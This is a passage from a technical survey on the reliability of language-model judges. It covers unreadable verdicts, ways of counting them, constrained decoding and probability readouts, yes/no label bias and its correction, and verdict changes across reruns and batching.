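The study has other limits. Its eight datasets contain 534 English-language items, and one person labelled them all, so a verdict counts as "correct" if it matches that person's opinion. The models are also old. Qwen2.5 500M failed the format test, whereas the newer Qwen-3 0.6B had almost no parse failures on the multiple-choice benchmarks of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, although those benchmarks used a simpler format.

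### Size, task, prompt or token limit

The results of Pourhanifeh and colleagues seem to show that size matters most. They tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters under several prompts, first with greedy decoding and then with ten sampled runs at temperature 0.7. Adding up their results by size gives these counts of invalid outputs:

| Model size | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
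| 1 billion | 10 of 36 (28%) | 116 of 360 (32%) |
| 3 billion | 5 of 36 (14%) | 52 of 360 (14%) |
| 8 billion | 1 of 84 (1%) | 32 of 840 (4%) |

The answers were harder to format than a yes-or-no verdict because a threat could belong to several of the six categories. The study used only six threats, so one failure under greedy decoding changes a model's rate by 17 percentage points.

The prompt had large effects that the averages don't show. Of the 32 invalid outputs from sampled 8-billion-parameter models, 25 came from Foundation-Sec-8B under a single prompt, which included worked examples but left out the model's chat format. With the chat format, the same model produced no invalid outputs in 60 attempts.

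The chat format doesn't always help, though. Llama-3.2-1B, also sampled with worked examples, produced 42 invalid outputs out of 60 with its chat format and 10 out of 60 without it. A prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes and tasks. The table shows the percentage of outputs from which their parser could not extract an answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, HotpotQA asks questions about supplied passages, GSM8K contains school math word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

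| Model | MMLU | HotpotQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 9.0 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3 3B | 21.8 | 17.1 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

Model size explains part of the variation. On HotpotQA, the Llama models' failure rate falls steadily from 28.9 percent to zero as size increases. But Llama-3 70B failed on 92 percent of the MATH problems, five times as often as the 8B model, and Qwen-3 0.6B failed less often than the much larger Llama-3 3B on both MMLU and HotpotQA. The task matters at least as much as size, since the 70B model's failure rate ranges from 0 to 92 percent across tasks.

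The effect of the token limit is harder to assess, because neither study varied it. Pourhanifeh and colleagues allowed 100 tokens, and some outputs stopped before the classification was complete. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues allowed 2,048, which long solutions to hard problems may well exceed. But the limit is unlikely to be the main reason for Llama-3 70B's failures on MATH. Parse failures lowered its measured accuracy on that benchmark by 71.5 points, so about 78 percent of its unreadable outputs contained a correct answer. Most of these outputs had evidently reached an answer and then left out the required phrase.

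Limits do matter when they are tight, as they were for the reasoning models that Laddha and colleagues restricted to ten tokens.

The evidence suggests that models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters are more likely to produce output with no readable verdict. Among larger models, the model family, the task and the prompt matter more than size. A current model with 8 billion parameters or more can often keep parse failures to one or two percent when it makes a simple choice between fixed labels. Harder items can raise the rate sharply, so a format test on easy items is a poor guide to how a judge will do on difficult ones. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the parser could read no answer in 25 percent of the outputs from Llama-3 8B and 51 percent of those from OLMo-3 32B.

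A stricter prompt can also make answers worse. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to reply with only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.6 to 43.1 percent, because the models could no longer work through the problem first. Judges may lose less accuracy, since in the same study, reasoning before the verdict did not make Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models more accurate at comparing answers with a reference.

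### Rules for counting failures

Suppose a judge labels 100 texts, and the parser reads 60 outputs as yes and 25 as no. It can read nothing in the other 15. The share of yes verdicts depends on what the evaluator does with those 15:

| Treatment of the 15 unreadable outputs | Yes rate |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 60/85 = 71% |
| Count them all as no | 60/100 = 60% |
| Count them all as yes | 75/100 = 75% |
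| Report both extremes | 60% to 75% |

**Dropping** them amounts to assuming that the unreadable outputs would have split between yes and no just as the readable ones did.

**Assigning unreadable verdicts to one class** makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Someone screening texts for harm might treat every unreadable verdict as "harmful" and have a person check those texts. But this distorts measures of the judge's quality. If unreadable outputs count as no, a judge that produces nothing readable has a specificity of 100 percent.

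**Counting unreadable outputs as errors** requires knowing the correct labels and applies to accuracy, not to the yes rate. If 85 of 100 outputs are readable and 75 of those verdicts are right, accuracy is 88 percent when the unreadable outputs are dropped and 75 percent when they count as errors. The second figure matters more to a user who needs a verdict for every text, because it measures how often a request to the judge produces a right one.

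CodeJudge-Eval (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which models judge whether programs work, gives no credit for an output with no recognisable choice. On the version with six labels, CodeLlama-Instruct 7B scored 5 percent, compared with 16 percent for random guessing. The model could have scored this low by choosing wrong labels or by choosing none. Telling the two apart requires statistics on failed answers, which the paper reports separately.

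Pourhanifeh and colleagues multiply F1 by the share of valid outputs. Their results show why some such correction is needed. Under greedy decoding, the highest uncorrected F1, 75 percent, came from a 1-billion-parameter model that gave invalid outputs for four of the six threats, so its score was based only on the other two. The correction lowered its score to 25 percent, well below the 69 percent of the best 8-billion-parameter model.

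Retrying reduces the number of failures, but not evenly across texts. If a text's output is unreadable with probability f on each independent attempt, three attempts all fail with probability f³, which is 0.1 percent for f = 0.1 and 73 percent for f = 0.9. The remaining failures therefore come mostly from the texts most likely to fail. At temperature 0, the same prompt will usually fail in the same way again, and changing the prompt or temperature for the retry means using a slightly different judge.

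Retrying can also bias the verdicts. For example, a judge might answer yes in 40 percent of attempts and no in 20 percent, and run out of tokens in the other 40 percent. Repeating the request until a verdict appears would then give yes two times out of three. But if the unfinished attempts would all have ended in no, because arguments for no take longer to write, a higher token limit would give no 60 percent of the time.

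**Bounding** assumes only that each missing verdict would have been yes or no. If Y of N texts get a readable yes and U get unreadable output, the yes rate lies between Y/N and (Y + U)/N. The bounds differ by the failure rate, U/N, which is 15 percentage points here.

Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't narrow with a larger sample. With 10,000 texts and the same proportions, sampling uncertainty would be about one point either way, but the bounds would still be 60 and 75 percent. The bounds describe only the verdicts the judge would have given, and those verdicts may be wrong.

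### When dropping failures biases the result

Let f be the share of unreadable outputs, r the yes rate among the readable ones, and u the yes rate that the unreadable ones would have had. The full yes rate is (1 − f)r + fu, while dropping the failures gives r. The difference is

bias = f(r − u).

Dropping unreadable outputs is therefore harmless if they are rare or unrelated to the verdict. In the example, f is 0.15 and r is 0.71. If 10 or 11 of the 15 unreadable outputs would have been yes, the bias is close to zero. If only 3 would have been yes, the true yes rate is 63 percent, and dropping all 15 overstates it by nearly 8 points.

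Whether a judge gives a readable verdict often depends on the text being judged. A judge that refuses to judge harmful material loses mostly the texts it should flag. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are harmful, and the judge refuses a quarter of those but none of the harmless ones. Even if all its other verdicts are right, dropping the refusals gives a harmful rate of 30 out of 90, or 33 percent instead of 40. Tight token limits can skew the rate in a similar way when one kind of answer needs longer explanations than the other.

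Averages over several datasets can hide unreadable verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber weight each dataset's F1 by its number of usable outputs, so a dataset counts for less when the judge often fails to give a readable verdict on it. For example, a judge that returns 25 readable verdicts on the 34 jailbreak items is scored only on those 25, and the jailbreak set gets less weight in the judge's overall score.

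Comparisons between systems are especially vulnerable to unreadable verdicts. Suppose the 100 texts in the example are answers from one chatbot, and a second chatbot gets 68 yeses and 32 noes with no failures. Dropping the failures puts the first chatbot ahead, by 71 to 68 percent. But if every verdict had been readable, the first chatbot's share of yeses could have been anywhere from 60 to 75 percent, so the verdicts don't show which chatbot is better.

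Reading the failed outputs can often settle such a case. If a person can identify the intended verdict in 12 of the 15, with 4 yeses and 8 noes, the first chatbot's yes rate must be between 64 and 67 percent, so the second chatbot is ahead whatever the other three verdicts would have been.

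## Reading the verdict from token probabilities or constrained output

An evaluator can avoid parsing free text by reading the verdict from the model's token probabilities or by restricting its output to the allowed labels. Both methods nearly always return a verdict, even when the model was not about to give one.

### Masking and renormalising

Constrained decoding steps in after the model has scored the possible next tokens and before the software picks one. It sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and scales up the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token s as

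P_C(s) = P(s) / Z,

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all allowed tokens.

Suppose a model reads the goldfish statement and gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.02. The other 0.95 goes to words such as "The", which might begin "The claim is a popular myth." If the mask allows only the two labels, Z is 0.05, "yes" rises to 0.03/0.05, or 60 percent, and greedy decoding returns "yes" every time. Without the mask, the model would almost always write something else first, and might then conclude "no". The forced "yes" looks the same in the output whether Z was 0.05 or 0.99.

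Labels of several tokens cause another problem, because the mask works one token at a time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of masking myopic. Suppose the labels are "harmful" and "not_harmful", and the model gives a probability of 0.08 to "harmful" and 0.12 to "not". Without the mask, it would follow "not" with "_harmful" only a quarter of the time, and otherwise with something like "sure". The full label "not_harmful" therefore has a probability of 0.03, well below the 0.08 for "harmful". With the mask, the model chooses between the first tokens alone, so it picks "not" 60 percent of the time and can then continue only with "_harmful". Single-token labels avoid this problem.

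### A score instead of a label

A probability readout does the same division without generating text. The score is the total probability of the yes tokens divided by the total for both labels, here 0.6. The evaluator can then choose a threshold, for example accepting a text only if its score is above 0.9.

*Auditing the Judge* shows how much information a yes-or-no verdict loses compared with a score. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics, AUROC was 0.873 using the score and 0.582 using the verdict.

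For a two-valued verdict, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.582 corresponds to an acceptance gap of 0.16. A score with AUROC A always has some threshold with a gap of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which is about 0.50 for this judge's scores. Moving the threshold would therefore have made the judge far more useful. Finding the right threshold requires labelled items, and it may lie very close to 0 or 1, since 96 percent of the model's scores were within 0.02 of one or the other.

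The evaluator must also decide which tokens count as each label. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, a careless search for words starting with "no" matches 765 tokens, including " not" and " November". In this study, the choice hardly affected AUROC. Exact matching changed it by at most 0.0011, and using only the 20 most probable tokens, typically all that a commercial provider reveals, changed it by less than 0.0001. These judges nearly always had a verdict among their most probable tokens, which is not true of every judge.

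### When the first token is not a verdict

Villuri and colleagues tested what happens when an evaluator forces a verdict from a judge that was about to write something else. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The judges compared 620 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, which has technical questions suited to step-by-step work, and 419 from LLMBar, which has short tests of instruction following. They saw each pair in both orders and were told to answer with exactly one character, such as X or Y.

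The researchers read every verdict in two ways. For the forced read, they took whichever label scored higher at the first position, even if another token outscored both. For the generated read, they let the model write up to 500 tokens and searched the text for phrases such as "the answer is X", with one retry at 1,500 tokens.

On 924 pairs, the judge would not have opened with a label in at least one of the two orders. A verdict flips if the judge chooses the same position after the responses swap places. The forced verdict flipped on 89.7 percent of these pairs, and in 827 of the 829 flips the judge chose the first position, so the forced verdicts mostly reflected which response came first. The generated verdict flipped on 47.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

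Accuracy was similar under the two readouts, differing by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels, and by 6.7 points at most. This is partly because a judge that always picks the first response is right in one of the two orders, so it scores 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

A yes-or-no judge of single texts doesn't have this protection. If forced reads of undecided texts nearly all came out as yes, the final count of yeses would include almost every undecided text that deserved a no. Villuri and colleagues tested only pairs, so the size of this effect on single texts is unknown.

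Even when a judge's output opens with a label, its final verdict may differ. For each judge, the researchers took 300 pairs on which the first token was a label and compared that label with the verdict at the end of the generated text. The two differed on 5.5 percent of readable outputs for Qwen3-4B, 5.4 percent for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B. When they differed, the judge typically wrote X, reasoned about both responses, and concluded that Y was better.

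How often a judge opens with a label is hard to predict. Qwen3-8B did so on 51 percent of JudgeBench pairs with the labels X and Y, 68 percent with 1 and 2, and 100 percent of LLMBar pairs. The share didn't rise steadily with model size, since the 4B model opened with a label more often than both the 1.7B and the 8B. The 89.7 percent figure comes entirely from Qwen3 models, because the other two judges had only 19 undecided pairs between them.

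### Is the leftover probability only noise?

Comparing only the probabilities of the allowed answers can be informative even when a model rarely begins its reply with one of them. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that Llama-3.1-8B opened with a valid option letter on only 9.5 percent of questions from the MMLU exam. When they compared only the letters' probabilities, the model got 63.1 percent right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

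Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with film reviews. They asked four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters to answer "Positive" or "Negative", then allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points but stayed between 76 and 86 percent. These models could already answer and only had to use a less likely word. On JudgeBench, the undecided judges may have needed to work through the problem first, which would explain why their forced verdicts reflected so little besides position.

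Cappelletti and colleagues also tested a remedy called prefilling, in which the software writes the start of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid first tokens on MMLU from 9.5 to 99.3 percent and its accuracy under the ordinary readout from 63.1 to 68.4 percent. Telling the model in the prompt to answer only with an option gave an accuracy of 63.7 percent. Prefilling worked less well for Phi-4-14B, whose share of valid first tokens rose only from 11 to 41 percent.

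A prefix also helps when a label could begin an ordinary phrase, as "A" does in "A possible answer could be C" and "No" does in "No doubt this is true". But it does not let the model reason any more before answering. Without a prefix, the first token can be much less reliable than the written answer. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token answer differed from its written answer on 51.4 percent of MMLU questions. The first-token answers were 34.9 percent accurate and the written answers 41.0 percent.

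### What a required format does to accuracy

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, argues that constraining output harms small models. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered synthetic arithmetic, logic and similar problems. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 61.5 percent of outputs fitted the schema (the allowed fields and values), and 19.7 percent of answers were right. When a mask enforced a schema with room only for the answer, every output was valid, but only 11.0 percent of answers were right.

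Much of that loss disappears for a program that can use only valid output. Ray found that answers both right and usable fell only from 12.0 to 11.0 percent, while valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent. For someone counting verdicts, the mask would have replaced missing data with wrong data, which is harder to notice. The mask made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate but lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 20 points.

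Ray's most striking result is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B filled in calendar entries correctly 91.5 percent of the time when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0 percent of the time when a mask enforced it. With the mask, it usually failed by getting the meeting's length wrong. All the outputs were valid in both cases, so the mask should have had little to remove. The drop may come from something the validity check ignores, such as spacing or field order, or from another difference between the two set-ups.

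Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. They had six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answer questions in mathematics, science and logic, using JSON or one of three other formats. They scored answers even when the format was wrong.

| Condition | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | not required | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
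| Prompt asks and a mask enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered the score by 4.2 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. An evaluator who removes the mask but keeps the format instructions would therefore recover only 1.6 of the 5.8 points lost. The table also shows that constrained output can be incomplete, because the model may reach its token limit before writing a closing brace that the mask requires.

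Nguyen and colleagues defend constrained decoding with a short proof. For a given prompt and the reasoning so far, if the format allows the correct answer, masking divides that answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so the probability can't fall. In the goldfish example, the probability of "no" as the first token rises from 0.02 to 0.40.

The proof is sound, but it compares the forced answer only with an immediate answer in the same format. It doesn't compare 0.40 with the probability that the model would have reached "no" after a few sentences of reasoning. Masking also raises the probability of wrong labels, and when there are two single-token labels, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The mask produces more verdicts without making the model better at telling true statements from false ones.

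Some of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues report also depend on strict parsing. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 0 to 86.7 percent when a mask enforced JSON. But the researchers counted valid JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in code-block markers, which a more tolerant parser would remove.

The film-review test is closer to yes-or-no judging. When the mask allowed only "Positive" and "Negative", accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points from the unconstrained result. The mask seems harmless for a simple classification that a model can answer in one word. Ray's and Lee's larger losses come from multi-step tasks.

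### Verdict before or after the reasoning

The order of the fields in a JSON format determines whether the model gives its verdict before or after its reasons. Reasons written after the verdict can't change it. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that models that write from left to right, as ordinary chat models do, are significantly less accurate when they must answer before reasoning.

For judges, the evidence on reasoning before the verdict is more mixed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Qwen3-30B's stability on difficult comparisons worsened by 52 percent when it gave only a verdict instead of explaining itself first, while the strongest models stayed about as stable or improved. But reasoning did not improve accuracy in the reference comparisons by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, and in *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles*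 (2025), a Qwen2.5 model that compared images was slightly more accurate when it answered before reasoning. Reasoning seems to help most when the judge has to work something out to reach a verdict.

Reasoning first also leaves more text to parse. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found more parsing errors when models gave their reasons first. Constraining only the final verdict can prevent these errors. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), parse failures fell from about 24 percent to almost none under a schema that kept the explanation before the verdict.

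Letting the model reason outside the required format also helps. Nguyen and colleagues enforced a JSON answer, with the reasoning either inside the JSON or in free text before it. On school mathematics, reasoning in free text raised accuracy from 63.4 to 75.8 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 90.9 to 91.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a separate request. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, but it requires a second call.

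However, the verdict token's probability is no longer a useful score once the model has reasoned. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the large open model gpt-oss-120b explained its view of a factual claim and then chose one of four verdicts. The chosen verdict's probability was at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses, so no threshold could separate confident verdicts from doubtful ones.

### Correcting a preference for one label

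A forced choice between two labels may also reflect a preference for one of the words. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement with the question. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences for "yes" in some models and for "no" in others.

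In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured and corrected this preference in 12 open models, half of them plain models and half chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On yes-or-no questions where half the correct answers were "yes", the models leaned moderately towards "no", though larger models and chat models were less biased.

Their correction uses about 100 labelled questions, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. Let m be the log-probability of yes minus that of no for one item, and let m̄ be the average of m over the labelled questions. The corrected value is

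m′ = m − m̄.

If m̄ is −1.2, an item with m = −0.5 gets m′ = 0.7, and its verdict changes from no to yes. Subtracting m̄ is the same as lowering the threshold on the yes score from 0.5 to 0.23. The correction moves every item by the same amount, so it can't improve the judge's ranking.

On four sets of yes-or-no questions, the correction improved the accuracy of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0 to 5.8 percentage points and that of the plain version by 6.6 to 28.9 points. Even when accuracy improves little, the correction can bring the share of yes answers much closer to the true share. On one set of reading questions, where the true share was 50 percent, it reduced the chat model's error in that share from 13 points to about 1, while accuracy rose by only 2.1 points.

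An evaluator without labelled items can estimate the preference from an empty input such as "N/A" (contextual calibration) or from the average over a batch of unlabelled items (batch calibration). Bhatt and Ivanova found that their own method usually reduced bias most. Batch averages are risky when the true answers are unevenly split between yes and no. If 95 of 100 statements are accurate, a high average margin mostly reflects their accuracy, and subtracting it can turn many correct yeses into noes.

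Corrections rarely carry over to new conditions. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one prompt's correction to another prompt, it kept at least 80 percent of its benefit in only 10 percent of cases. The share was also 10 percent for transfers between models, and 22 percent for transfers between datasets. An evaluator who rewords the prompt should therefore recalibrate.

Reversing the question, for example by asking whether a statement is false, is a common check for label preference, but a changed verdict can have several causes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies the direction of the question, the labels and their order independently to separate three preferences: for the word "yes" or "no", for the option printed first, and for affirming whatever the question proposes.

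### Choosing a readout

| Readout | What it measures | Failures it removes | Failures it hides or creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsed free text | The verdict that the model writes | None | Missing verdicts and parser errors |
| Mask on the first token | Which label is more probable as an immediate answer | Missing and invalid labels | Hides refusals and indecision; can return position or label preference as a verdict |
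| Probabilities at the first token | How strongly the model favours one label as an immediate answer | Missing labels; a poorly placed threshold | Same as for the mask; the score needs calibration |
| Free reasoning, then a masked verdict | The conclusion of one reasoning text | Most parse failures | Hides how often other reasoning texts would end differently |

For simple classifications, reading the verdict from the first token's probabilities takes little compute and may be accurate enough, provided the evaluator also records Z, the total probability of the labels. A low Z identifies items on which the model was likely to write something other than a label. When a judgment takes several steps, it is safer to let the model reason freely and constrain only the verdict.

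Villuri and colleagues propose a compromise that accepts the judge's first token as the verdict when it is a label and generates text only when it isn't. In their tests, this avoided 85.5 percent of the generation. Among pairs where the first token was a label, up to 5.5 percent received a different verdict from the one the judge would have reached by generating text.

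## Repeated runs of the same prompt

Even when a parser can read a judge's verdict, the verdict may change if the judge receives the same prompt again. If the software samples tokens, some verdicts depend on chance, and the temperature affects how many. Temperature 0 removes the sampling, but verdicts from shared servers can still change.

### What temperature does to a verdict

A one-token judge with a margin of 1 returns its more likely label in 73 percent of runs at temperature 1 and 88 percent at temperature 0.5. Two runs therefore disagree 39 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 21 percent at temperature 0.5. The table gives the disagreement rate for other margins.

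| Margin between the labels | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 48% | 50% |
| 1 | <0.1% | 21% | 39% |
| 4 | <0.1% | <0.1% | 4% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 almost eliminates disagreement between runs when the margin between yes and no is 4, but hardly affects it when the margin is 0.2. When yes and no are nearly tied, the answer keeps changing between runs until the temperature is very low.

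Temperature also changes the number of yeses. Suppose a judge favors yes by a log-odds margin of 1 on 80 of 100 statements and favors no by the same margin on the other 20. Greedy decoding returns 80 yeses. Sampling at temperature 1 returns 64 on average, because about 27 percent of the answers in each group flip.

Reruns at temperature 1 would not reveal this shift. If two runs disagree on a share D of N texts, and the answers vary independently across texts, the standard deviation of the yes rate between runs is √(D/(2N)). In the example that is 4.4 percentage points, so most runs would return between 55 and 73 yeses, while greedy decoding gives 80.

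### Why verdicts change at temperature 0

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave results identical to the last bit, contrary to the common assumption that these processors add numbers in an unpredictable order because they do so much at once. On a shared server, however, the batch varies, meaning the group of requests that the server processes together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the processor's routines split up long sums differently depending on the size of the input. A request that arrives at a busy time may therefore have its numbers added in a different order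 than it would at a quiet time, and the small differences build up from layer to layer.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token differed between the two at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19 percent), and in all 62 cases the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. A second run of the texts alone gave the same results as the first.

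The number format had a large effect on how many tokens changed. On one type of graphics processor, 45 tokens changed in a standard 16-bit format and 320 changed in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format commonly used to run models. None changed with 32-bit numbers.

A one-token verdict with a margin of 1 should therefore survive changes of batch at temperature 0, and only near-ties between YES and NO are at risk. A judge that reasons first is more at risk, since it may write hundreds of tokens and one changed token can change the rest of the text. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model solve school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of its solutions differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. Training the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens reduced this to 38.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training widened the gap whether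 or not the leading token was right, so it could also make errors more stable.

A quick test can miss score changes caused by batching. In bfloat16, changing the batch altered the gap between the top two scores at about 54 percent of positions in 256-token texts, but at none in 512-token texts. Someone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation, the router that sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the routing can depend on server load and on tiny numerical differences. The paper also reports occasional divergences, concentrated at a few token positions, across thousands of requests to OpenAI's servers with fixed random seeds. A fixed seed makes the software draw the same random numbers but does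 not control rounding. It can also make a judge look more stable than it is, because every rerun repeats the same draw.

Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that such routines roughly halve a model's speed. People who run a small judge on their own machine can instead keep the hardware, software and batches the same every time, which slows the model less.

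*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that these numerical shifts may also matter above temperature 0. For a one-token judge, that effect is slight. At temperature 1, moving the margin by 0.05 changes the probability of yes by at most 1.25 percentage points, which is small compared with the randomness of sampling.

### Reruns on single texts

Most rerun studies have models compare pairs of answers. *Rating Roulette* is more useful for yes-or-no judging because in one of its tests, models judged whether a summary was consistent (0) or inconsistent (1) with its source article. Three models judged about 5,200 summaries three times each at temperature 0.6. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across the three runs, and balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

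| Judge | Alpha | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

With two labels, the disagreement expected by chance is at most about half. An alpha of 0.33 therefore means that two runs disagreed on at most 34 percent of summaries. The limits for the other two judges are 19 and 11 percent. The true rates were lower than these limits if one label was much more common than the other.

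*Rating Roulette* attributes the higher alphas to newer and larger models, but its results don't support the claim about size. Llama was the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and the least consistent. Qwen3 has 32 billion, and the DeepSeek model comes from a family with no model larger than 32 billion. The two more consistent judges are also reasoning models, and three judges are too few to separate the effects of age, size and reasoning.

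The top-p setting also affects these figures. It limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability, which was 90 percent for Llama. If one label alone reaches 90 percent, the software always returns it. For a one-token judge at temperature 0.6, this happens whenever the margin exceeds 1.3. If Llama answered in one token, as the prompt asked, its answers varied only on summaries with smaller margins, and they would have been even less consistent without top-p.

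Greedy decoding, which turns sampling off, was about as accurate as a single sampled run. The losses were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no larger than the standard deviation between single runs of the same judge (2.06, 0.50 and 0.32). The paper nevertheless concludes that turning sampling off hurts accuracy.

At temperature 0, single-text verdicts can be very repeatable, as the five-run agreement of Biskupski and Kleber's preselected judges shows.

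Yagubyan had two OpenAI models rate single answers on a scale of 1 to 10, 50 times each, at temperature 1. Ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If a rating of 9 or more counted as a yes, answers averaging close to 9 would often switch between yes and no, while an answer averaging 6 almost never would. Nearly 45 percent of the variation in the ratings was noise between runs. These answers were all good, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4, and the share of noise would be smaller for a more varied set.

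### Reruns on pairs of answers

In the main experiment of Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. Both are inexpensive models whose sizes OpenAI has not published. They compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differed from the majority verdict.

| Judge | T = 1 | T = 0 |
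|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

The average flip rates at temperature 1 combine stable pairs with unstable ones. The two judges' median flip rates were 4 and 6 percent, but each judge had eight pairs above 20 percent. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on eight pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten.

The order of the two answers changed at random between runs, so these were not exact reruns of the same prompt. A judge that always picks the first answer would never change its verdict on an identical prompt, but with a shuffled order each answer would win about half the time, and the flip rate would be close to 50 percent. Apart from sampling error, shuffling can raise the flip rate but not lower it, so 13.3 and 13.9 percent are upper limits on what rerunning alone would produce.

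Order effects may also explain some of the flips that remained at temperature 0. Yagubyan attributes them to rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers. But GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50 percent on one pair, which a fixed preference for one position would produce if the ten runs were split evenly between the two orders. Repeating the test with the order held constant would show whether order contributed.

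The reported preference for the first position is also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini chose "A" as the majority winner on 21 of 29 pairs, but the study uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answers GPT-4o-mini had written. If "A" has the second meaning in these verdicts, the judge may have preferred its own answers rather than the first position.

In a smaller test, Yagubyan rewrote the prompt and ran both judges 20 times on each of ten pairs with each version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because when a judge is evenly split on a pair, two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt would often produce opposite majorities. The new prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

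*Pinned and Still Unstable* kept the order of the answers fixed. Four models on Google's cloud platform compared the answers of ten chat models with those of a reference model, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. The prompts were 500 user requests from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. In this study, the flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
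|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |

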